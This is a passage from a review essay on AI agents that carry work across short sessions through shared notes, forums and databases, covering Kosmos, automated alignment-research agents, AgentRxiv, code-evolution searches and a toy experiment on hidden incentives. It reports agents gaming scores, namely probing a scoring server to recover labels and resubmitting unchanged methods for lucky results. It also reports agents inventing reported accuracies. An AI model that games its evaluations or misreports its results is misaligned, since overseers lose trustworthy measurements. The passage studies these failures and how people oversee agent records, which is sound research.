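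In all these projects, the developers wanted a series of sessions to work as one long project, and they used resets only where they helped. As the models improved, Anthropic's engineer removed the resets because they no longer helped enough to justify the overhead. A laboratory that wants short sessions for safety may therefore have to keep them after they stop helping the work. Meanwhile, the files it uses to make short sessions productive will extend the effective horizon.

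## Research agents that share a notebook, a world model or a forum

A coding agent's shared files mostly describe what to build and how much of it works. A research record also has to hold findings, some of which will be wrong. Agents in later episodes use those findings to choose their next question, so the record affects the direction of the work as well as its progress. Kosmos, a system that analyses scientific data, keeps such a record, as do two teams of Claude agents that study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

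### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks in parallel. Some write and run code to analyse the data, while others search the literature and read papers. When the tasks finish, Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a store that its developers call a structured world model. It then queries the store to propose tasks for the next cycle.

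The world model here is a record of what the system has found so far, organised so that each claim in a final report can link to the analysis or paper behind it. In other AI research, the term often means a learned simulation of an environment. In an average run, the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers across 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks. A run of 20 cycles that used all 12 hours would spend about 36 minutes on each cycle. Although the tasks are short episodes, the effective horizon can be as long as the whole run.

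Kosmos's analysis of one dataset shows how a finding moves between tasks. Researchers had cooled mice by activating neurons that lower body temperature, and the cooled mice suffered smaller brain injuries. The researchers measured small molecules in the animals' brains, and Kosmos had to work out which changes in metabolism might explain the protection. Task r2 found that cooling had the greatest effect on nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Task r11 then found that nucleotides had increased while the molecules that cells make them from had decreased, which suggested that the cells were making nucleotides from recycled material. A literature task found that cells use this route to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen. Task r15 tested a rival explanation, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, and found no strong correlation between nucleotides and the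 raw materials for that route.

The original researchers had drawn the same main conclusion in a study that was unpublished when Kosmos ran. Nine of Kosmos's 15 top-ranked molecules were also in their top 15. But Kosmos ruled out the rival explanation without enough evidence. The data gave each molecule's amount at a single moment, and distinguishing the two routes requires measurements over time, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

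Interpretation was also the weak point in a wider check. The team asked scientists to test each of 102 statements from three reports with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited.

| Type of statement | Share the scientists judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
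| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so that accuracy rate is rough. Interpretations probably still matter most to later cycles, because a wrong explanation can misdirect the next ten tasks, while a wrong number may spoil just one comparison. The scientists tested statements from finished reports, so their check doesn't measure how often an error in the store led to a wasted cycle.

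Academic groups that worked with the developers estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months to produce. They also counted a larger number of valuable findings after 20 cycles than after five or ten. Later cycles may have produced more by building on earlier ones, but they also added more analyses, and 200 unconnected tasks would probably produce more findings than 50.

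### Agents with a forum and a score

The first of the two alignment projects, from April 2026, gave its agents a problem with a numerical answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure is the performance gap recovered,

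PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Agents could post findings to a shared forum, upload and download copies of code, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The team kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so no agent could delete them by accident.

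In development runs, the team tried three ways for agents to read the forum: a keyword search, a more flexible search tool, and a copy of every post in each agent's sandbox. Copying the posts worked best. With the search tools, agents mostly typed keywords and so found only what they already knew to look for, while an agent with all the posts could browse.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The team tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. In a third trial, the team applied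 one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training software, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The second project is closer to a chain of short episodes, because its agents start a fresh session for every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents trained small models with about two to seven billion weights to reduce one fault at a time.

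Before a team starts, four other agents survey the literature and write an entry on each useful method, with instructions for reproducing it. In each session, an agent reads this survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web and chooses a method. It describes the method in a short paper with no results and submits its code to a monitor, another instance of Claude. If the monitor approves, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes and sends it to a separate evaluator. The result goes on the shared forum with a copy of the code. The agent starts its next session with a memory file of what it has tried and how each attempt scored. The sessions continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

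For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, and a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. The evaluator also disqualifies methods that clearly damage general abilities, but this check is fairly loose. On five of the faults, the best method passed even though it lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 9.5 to 12 points.

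On all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test or revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

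High scores also became less informative near the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two faults, prompt injection and deception. They used Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the response from 1 to 10, with lower grades for safer behaviour. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it processes, the grade fell from 7.8 for a method near the bottom of the leaderboard to 2.5 for one in the middle, and then only to 2.1 for the winner. For deception, the winner was no safer than the middle-ranked method. With so few methods audited, this is only weak evidence that the later gains came partly from fitting the benchmarks.

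### How ideas spread through a team

Among these agents, it is easier to see how ideas move across a whole team than from one session to another. On jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful, agents started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. They switched to preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, once that began to score higher. Results from earlier sessions thus changed what agents tried in later ones, though an agent could have learned of those results from its own memory file instead of the forum.

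The agents shared more detailed knowledge through the survey. Partway through a run on sycophancy, one agent added an entry on using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher to preserve a model's other abilities. The entry included the steps, the training settings and when the technique was likely to help. Any of the five agents could then use the technique in a new session without repeating the search.

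The agents did converge on the same ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. In a further experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different human proposals, one for each agent, and gave others a single proposal to share. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured variety with Shannon entropy,

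H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods in family i. Equal use of all eight families gives 3 bits, and use of only one gives 0. Teams with five proposals started at 1.9 bits and teams with one at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, both were near 0.4 bits, roughly what results when ten of eleven methods in a row belong to the same family. The teams with human proposals also did no better than teams without any.

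Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Giving each agent its own loosely described direction kept the team varied and led to faster progress and a higher final score. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Chen and colleagues told agents to try the human proposal properly but let them abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The projects also used different models and problems.

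It is unclear how much of the convergence came from sharing. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the dominant methods in the literature, and five copies of one model that have read the same survey might agree without reading one another's posts. Convergence also didn't clearly hurt results. Across the ten faults, teams that explored more broadly didn't score higher, and in a single trial on sycophancy, a team without the forum did worse than one with it. But narrow searches may miss good methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a judge model rated as surprising, the best method for power-seeking was much safer in audits than the best from the ordinary search, though the best method for sycophancy was less safe.

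### Who writes the record and who can read it

In Kosmos, software writes the summaries and decides how to use them. People set the objective at the start and can later trace the citations in a report to the code or papers. The nine weak-to-strong agents decided for themselves what to post, and researchers followed the experiments on a dashboard.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents less control. An agent describes its own method, but the evaluator supplies the score. The software locks the text of the paper before training starts, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the result. A monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the paper if it misdescribes the method or leaves out an important detail.

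The team wrote the rules partly so that people could read these papers. But the agents produced 1,601 methods, so Chen and colleagues used a model to search the full transcripts for cheating. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one such resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard. A lucky score on a shared leaderboard can mislead other agents too, because they use the leaderboard to choose what to build on.

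A leaderboard measurement can at least be repeated, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about research that people find hard to judge. They argue that even honest agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice. If such a result entered a shared record, later episodes would start from it, and their agreement with it would look like further support.

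### Notes and research skill

People become better researchers with practice. After years of failed experiments, a researcher may distrust a result that looks too clean without remembering the case that taught her to. AI agents have collectively run far more experiments than any one person, and they can keep logs, write down predictions and review their mistakes. Yet this experience hasn't made them as good as an experienced researcher at taking a project from a question to a finished result.

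One explanation is that written lessons are hard to use. A later session has to find a lesson, recognise that it applies and combine it with others, and models struggle with many interdependent ideas in a single context window. People seem to compress such lessons through practice until they can apply them without looking anything up. Training a model's weights on its own experience might do something similar, but developers often can't tell which parts of a long run to reinforce, and careless updates can damage the model's existing abilities.

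In the most direct test, Ou and Burnham (2026), at the research organisation Epoch AI, let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write down the lessons they learned from playing a complex board game. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the models' performance didn't improve even after 30 trials.

In their own test on research, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent with a research log, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and six days. One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The agents couldn't see the papers, and the papers' authors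 then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering, including finding and fixing problems with rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses that the authors thought were reasonable and similar to their own, but dropped them after small, weak tests.

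The agent with the personality question planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a negative result, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. The agents' own reviewers, other model instances that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a helper that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely used helpers this way.

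Some of the failures did involve memory. The agents followed instructions less and less as the work went on, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to compaction. Both papers exceeded a page limit that the agents had acknowledged at the start. A software fault also forced the agents to restart from their project files, 14 times in the table project and five times in the personality project. The project with more restarts got the lower score, but the two papers had similar faults, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much. Another run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems.

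Two projects are too few to establish what agents in general can do. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the main researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The original authors had months to work on their papers, although both Claude agents spent less than half of their model budgets.

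The alignment agents are the best evidence for the other side. Their results improved as the record grew, even though their weights stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues report that later methods generally scored higher than earlier ones, as one would expect if sessions were building on previous work. This is better evidence than a rising best score, because the best of 150 random attempts will usually beat the best of ten. Wen and colleagues question whether such agents need research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas in advance. They suggest that trying a wide variety of ideas might do as well if only the final results count.

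That works when an attempt takes half an hour and produces a reliable score. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was a fair test and whether a failure meant they should change the method or give up on the idea. A log can preserve bad decisions as well as good ones, and an agent that reads "this approach failed" in a later session may not think to repeat the test.

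The alignment agents' records also contained knowledge about one problem, such as which training methods reduce sycophancy in a particular small model. Such knowledge can make the next session on the same problem more productive without making the agent a better researcher. To test whether notes can also make an agent a better researcher, somebody would have to give agents the records of many earlier projects and see whether they made better decisions on a new one.

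## Research with the shared record removed

To measure what a shared record contributes, researchers have to repeat the work without it. The alignment agents nearly always had a forum or a memory file, and every worker in Ought's relay and the million-move puzzle received something from the one before, so those projects don't provide that comparison. Several groups have run comparisons close to it, and the results depended on the task. Agents that wrote research papers stopped improving early when they couldn't read their previous papers. In searches for better computer programs, independent attempts often matched elaborate systems that build on earlier programs.

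### How far independent attempts can go

Suppose a laboratory makes k attempts at a problem and passes nothing from one attempt to another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. The attempts don't need a shared record for this, but there must be a reliable way to recognise a success.

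Now suppose the result requires three discoveries in sequence, and an attempt has a 5% chance of making each one. An attempt that starts from nothing has to make all three, which happens once in 8,000 attempts. If the laboratory keeps each discovery, an attempt only has to make the next one.

| | Nothing kept | Each discovery kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of all three discoveries within 20 attempts | 0.25% | 7.5% |
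| Attempts needed for a 64% chance | About 8,200 | About 65 |

Without a record, the AI in the classifier project would have to notice the wrong labels, write the script and retrain the model in a single one-hour session.

The second column depends on somebody recognising a useful discovery when it happens. This is easy if the score rises at every step, but much harder if the first discovery makes no visible difference until the third is made. The laboratory may discard the first discovery before then.

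The simple formula can also be too optimistic when p is an average over many problems. If the model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving half the problems and no chance of solving the rest, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts at each would solve only 44% of them. More attempts would not help with the unsolved half, but a finding from outside might.

### Agents that couldn't read their earlier papers

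*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduces an archive where AI agents post research papers for other agents to read. The agents work in groups called "laboratories", with roles such as doctoral student and engineer. Each laboratory reads some literature, plans and runs an experiment, writes a paper, and then starts on the next one. Each paper took 1.4 hours on average, from reading to writing. The agents in these experiments used o3-mini.

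The laboratory's task was to raise the accuracy of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by changing how the model is prompted and reasons. Before each paper, the agents read five papers from their own archive and five from a public archive of human research. For the comparison, Schmidgall and Moor removed the agents' own papers and kept the public archive.

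| Condition | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no added technique | 70.2% |
| Best result without earlier agent papers | 73.4% and 73.8% |
| Best result with earlier agent papers, after 40 papers | 78.2% |

The isolated agents made little progress after about ten papers. At their best, they solved 18 more of the 500 problems than they had at the start, while the agents with a shared record solved 40 more.

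The agents with a record often revised or combined their earlier methods without being told to. For example, they improved a technique called Progressive Confidence Cascade. Their best method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has the model follow several lines of reasoning and combines the answers using confidence signals. It closely resembles published techniques, and the isolated agents had access to the same public archive. The record may therefore have helped mainly by showing which variations had already worked on this benchmark.

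Some of the advantage could come from fitting those 500 problems, since the agents used the same set throughout. But the best method also raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.7 points on three other sets of questions. With so few runs, some of the advantage could also be due to chance, although three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%, well above the isolated agents.

Schmidgall and Moor also ran three laboratories at once, each with immediate access to the others' papers. The best method reached 79.8%, and the average over the three laboratories was 78.7%. The parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory. If that means seven papers each, the group had written about 21 in total, so sharing saved time but hardly any work. The laboratories sometimes duplicated one another's experiments. The parallel run cost about $280 in total, compared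 with $92 for the single laboratory.

This is the clearest evidence that research agents benefit from their own record. But the test was narrow, with a fairly old model, one benchmark and a problem that suits small improvements to existing methods. The isolated agents also still had one kind of record, the human literature.

### Program searches that start over

A more extreme version of the experiment gives every attempt the same starting point. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and a database stores it. The system puts selected programs from the database into later prompts so the models can build on them.

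*AlphaEvolve* tests how much the database matters by using a version of the system that always gives the model the initial program. The researchers tested it on two problems: finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They ran each version three times with different random seeds. The paper shows the results as curves and reports that every component tested, including the database, made a significant difference.

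One of the matrix programs shows why restarting might hurt. It needed 15 successive changes, to parts as different as how the search begins and how it measures error. The system normally asks the model to edit an existing program, so a version that always restarts from the original would have to make all 15 changes in a single round of edits.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind and includes a similar test. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result, but the version that always restarted and a simpler form of evolution did not.

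Both tests show that these systems work worse when their developers switch off the database. They don't show that a record is necessary, because somebody who planned to work without one would design the attempts differently. For example, they could ask for a complete new program each time instead of edits.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried removing the shared record in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. In their first method, independent sampling, they ask the model many times for a complete program and keep the best one. In their second, sequential sampling, they generate a batch of programs, then show the model a few that ran successfully when they ask for the next batch. They choose those few at random, regardless of score.

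They compared both methods with two specialised systems on several kinds of task, giving every method the same budget on a given task. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, and AIDE was designed for machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle.

| Task | Budget for each problem | Specialised system | Independent sampling as good or better | Sequential sampling as good or better |
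|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, independent sampling took one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because independent attempts can all run at once. The researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a difference on any single problem may be luck.

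They were less constrained with the independent samples, since one large pool can stand in for many smaller experiments. If c of n programs in the pool match ShinkaEvolve's result, the chance that k programs drawn at random include at least one match is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the earlier formula adapted to a finite pool. With 100 matching programs out of 2,000, 20 draws again give a chance of about 64%.

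Comparing sequential with independent sampling shows the effect of a record more clearly, because the specialised systems differ from independent sampling in many other ways. On the mathematical bounds, sequential sampling was better on four problems, independent sampling was better on two, and they tied on three. Sequential sampling did better in seven of the ten Kaggle competitions, and independent sampling in the other three. Even a random handful of earlier programs seems to help somewhat, though ten competitions are too few to be sure.

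The Kaggle competitions are the closest of these tasks to everyday AI research, and independent sampling did worst on them. Programs written in a single attempt almost never ran, because the competition's description left out details about the data. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to let each attempt debug its own program until it worked. Anything learned about a faulty data file during one attempt would be lost when it ended, so the next attempt might have to debug the same problem.

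A record can also make a search worse. On the optimisation problems, Gideoni and colleagues suspect that building on earlier programs sometimes led ShinkaEvolve down poor paths, which fresh attempts avoided. They also suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have wasted some of its 50 programs on small edits.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A lab that keeps no record must still decide how long each attempt should last. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares three ways to spend 12 hours of agent time on Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task.

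| Use of the 12 hours | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| Two independent agents for 6 hours each, keeping the better result | 57.6 |
| Two agents that share a forum, for 6 hours each | 57.4 |

The single agents had already reached 52.0 after six hours, so the second six hours added less than a point. Almost all the benefit of a second agent came from having a second attempt. When scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two exceeds the mean, on average, by the standard deviation divided by √π. With a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, the gain is 5.9 points, so the expected score without any sharing is 57.9.

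The result covers one task and only ten teams of two. The six-hour scores also come from agents that expected to work for 12 hours and might have paced themselves differently with a shorter deadline. But in this case, agents working alone benefited little from their accumulated history, as did pairs from the forum.

Short attempts stop being useful when they end before an agent can achieve anything. Shortening an attempt lowers p in the earlier formula. If a full-length attempt succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts of a third the length together do better only if each succeeds more than 11% of the time.

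*SEAR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with agents that write control programs for robots. It compares one sustained session with the best of three independent attempts that each get a third of the time. Whether splitting helps depends on how long the model takes to reach its first success. When there is enough computing power, *SEAR* recommends running several full-length sessions in parallel instead of splitting one. The comparison isn't quite equal, because each restart gets its own allowance of submissions and may use more model output.

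### Three ways to handle the record

The first option is to run independent attempts with no shared record and select the best result. This suits the safety case for short episodes well, because no attempt builds on another, so the effective horizon is the length of one attempt. Somebody still has to store and compare the results, but the agents never see them.

Removing the shared record leads to repeated work, which grows very quickly when a result needs several discoveries in sequence. Repetition may be affordable when an attempt costs a few dollars, as a paper did in AgentRxiv, but not when each attempt trains a large model.

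Selecting the best of many attempts also requires accurate scores. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design small systems of model calls that answer questions from a mathematics competition. Each method selected its best design using noisy scores on one year's questions, and accuracy then fell by more than ten points on the next year's. The later questions may have been harder, but accuracy fell by only about five points for designs that took the most common of several answers. Testing the top designs again before choosing one helped independent sampling find a better design.

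The second option is for people to keep the record. They read what each episode produced and choose what the next one receives, so they have a chance to remove a mistake or an unwanted plan at every handoff. The work can still have a long effective horizon.

AlphaEvolve's users already do something like this. They give the system a written description of the problem and a starting program, then revise both based on the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months making these revisions as they discovered constraints they had left out and found better ways to reward valid solutions.

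This knowledge can improve results more than a better search method can. On one of the mathematical problems, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. People had carried the idea for the new formulation into the next round, and the attempts needed no memory.

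Agents that can't see one another's work can still use published research, which is a record that people keep. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares a program search with and without access to outside research. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the search raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without outside research and to 0.815 with it. Both versions kept a record of their own programs, so the test shows what the literature adds to such a record but not whether it could replace one. In AgentRxiv, progress soon stopped when the literature had to replace the agents' papers.

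People can also pass on advice that helps one method but hurts others. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert hints, such as where to place circles of different sizes. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. However, they made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the experts wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

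The larger burden is on people's time. At 15 minutes each, a person would need about 400 hours to read the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents. A reader could skip most of the failures, but later agents may need to know about those too. None of these experiments compares a human-filtered record with the agents' full record, so they don't show how much filtering would reduce progress.

The third option is to let agents write the record themselves, as they did in AgentRxiv. This saves the most human time and gives later episodes the most material, but it gives overseers the least control over what passes between episodes.

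Such an agent-written record can contain results that no experiment produced. Schmidgall and Moor found that some papers reported scores that didn't match the experiments. A tool for repairing broken code sometimes deleted the central part of a method to remove an error. In other cases, the code printed a realistic accuracy generated from random numbers. The researchers suspect that the agents' automatic reviewers encouraged this by favoring papers with higher scores. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy.

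*AgentDiscover* (2026) tests one kind of agent-written note more cleanly. Its agents search for solutions and store them in a shared database. At several points, the researchers copied a run and had another agent add guidance to the copy. Both versions then continued from the same database for two more rounds with no further guidance. The guided version ended with a better solution in 10 of 15 cases, a worse one in 3, and an equal one in 2. If guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the calculation treats copies from the same run as independent. The guidance probably helped, but both versions had the database, so the test shows little about what would happen without any record.

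In all these comparisons, a program could score the result. Scores make independent attempts look better, because the laboratory can pick a winner without understanding any of the attempts. They do the same for an agent-written record, because later agents can see which earlier ideas worked. Research on an open question has neither advantage. Kirgis and colleagues studied such questions, but all their agents kept a log, so we can't tell from their results whether agents without one would have done better or worse.

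## An experiment on short-sighted learners with one bit of memory

The projects described so far provide little evidence on whether training with memory gives a model objectives that extend across episodes, because the notes changed from session to session while the model's weights stayed the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this question in a very small setting. Their agent had one adjustable number and two actions, and only its last action persisted from one step to the next. They rewarded each step separately and checked whether the agent learned to give up reward now for more reward at the next step. With the simplest training it almost never did, but with some additions to the training it did so more often.

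### Memory as part of the environment

Researchers experimented with external memory for simple learners long before language models kept notes. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) divided an agent into a few memory bits and a learner that remembers nothing. At each step the learner receives its usual observation and the current bits, and its actions include setting and clearing them. The learner can treat the bits as part of its environment. The researchers compare this to leaving a book by the door so you'll remember to take it to work.

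One of their tests involves a cart that has to drive along a row of five locations, pick up a load at the far end and bring it back. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions, so it needs memory to choose the right direction. One bit is enough if the cart sets it at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left. Peshkin and colleagues gave the learner actions for setting and clearing the bit, but not the rule for using them. In most of their 50 runs, it found the shortest solution, which takes nine steps.

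A harder version had a second loading point, where picking up a load led to a penalty. Here the result depended on credit assignment. One algorithm, SARSA, blamed every choice on a failed trip equally. The other, a version of VAPS, adjusted each choice in proportion to

times taken − times expected,

so most of the blame fell on the unusual choice that had ruined the trip. VAPS consistently learned a nearly optimal route and SARSA did not.

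In both versions, a single reward at the end of the trip covered both writing the bit and using it later, so training could directly reinforce useful writing. Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when the reward for writing the bit leaves out the later benefit.

### The rewards

Their test is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. In this variant, the agent plays against its own past self. Its reward at each step is

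R = [1 if it cooperated last step] − [1/2 if it cooperates now] − 1/2,

which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |

In either row, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1/2. It also puts the agent in the top row instead of the bottom row for the next step, which raises that step's reward by 1. If the agent gives the next step's reward a weight w, cooperating changes the total by w − 1/2, so it increases the total only if w is above 1/2. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

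Krueger and colleagues set the weight to zero, so the agent should care only about the current step and defect. An agent passes the test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation here represents a system changing its surroundings to make its later tasks easier, which developers might not want. Their main example is a news site's recommendation system that has to predict what users will click. It can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call the second kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, because the system changes the data it will later receive.

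### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

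The classifier project contains an incentive to write the label-cleaning script, but training that credits each session only with its own score might hide that incentive. If the developers then changed the training method, the change could reveal the incentive even if the task and the scores stayed the same. The model might still never write such a script, perhaps because it isn't capable enough.

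This last possibility makes incentives hard to study in large systems. If a model doesn't sacrifice reward now for later reward, the training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or the model may have failed to find the right behaviour. Krueger and colleagues chose a test so simple that any learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if training revealed it.

### Why plain training passes

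The agent has one adjustable number, which determines its probability of defecting, p. The agent can't see its last action. The basic training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In this test, it used only the reward from the same step.

A short calculation shows what this does. Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in both rows of the table, so the average push on the adjustable number is

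p(1 − p)/2,

which is always towards defection. The average reward per step, meanwhile, is −p/2, so it falls as defection becomes more likely. Training therefore pushes the agent steadily towards lower long-run reward. In the experiment, the agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Carlsmith, who uses this test to illustrate the incentivized episode, was unsure whether plain training would always behave like this. An agent that starts a step in a good position gets more reward than it expected, which could strengthen whatever habits put it there. In this test the effect cancels out on average because the agent chooses each action without knowing its last one. A good starting position therefore gives the same boost to cooperating and defecting, in proportion to how often the agent does each.

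Krueger and colleagues also built a version in which a system predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one removes the random variation in the other at the next step, making it easier to predict. Ordinary gradient training passed this test too.

### Selection over a longer period

The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it ranks the agents by their reward on the most recent step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes the learning rate, which controls how much each update alters the agent. The agents still learn from one step's reward at a time.

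With this addition, agents often learned to cooperate. They did so more often when the population was large (up to 1,000 agents) and when T was small. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. The prediction test gave similar results.

One explanation is that the outer loop responds to effects that arrive after the step that caused them. By the last step of an interval, an agent's own earlier actions have created the position it is in. Under the formula above, an agent that defects 10% of the time earns −0.05 on average and one that defects 90% of the time earns −0.45, so the outer loop is more likely to copy the first. To test this explanation on its own, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over the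 last T steps. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when T was one and the outer loop compared only single steps. The researchers illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 because it cooperated the step before. The outer loop therefore copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the new copy also earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected the step before. If the same rules continue, both defectors earn −1/2 at the step after that, while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

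### Correlation with the past

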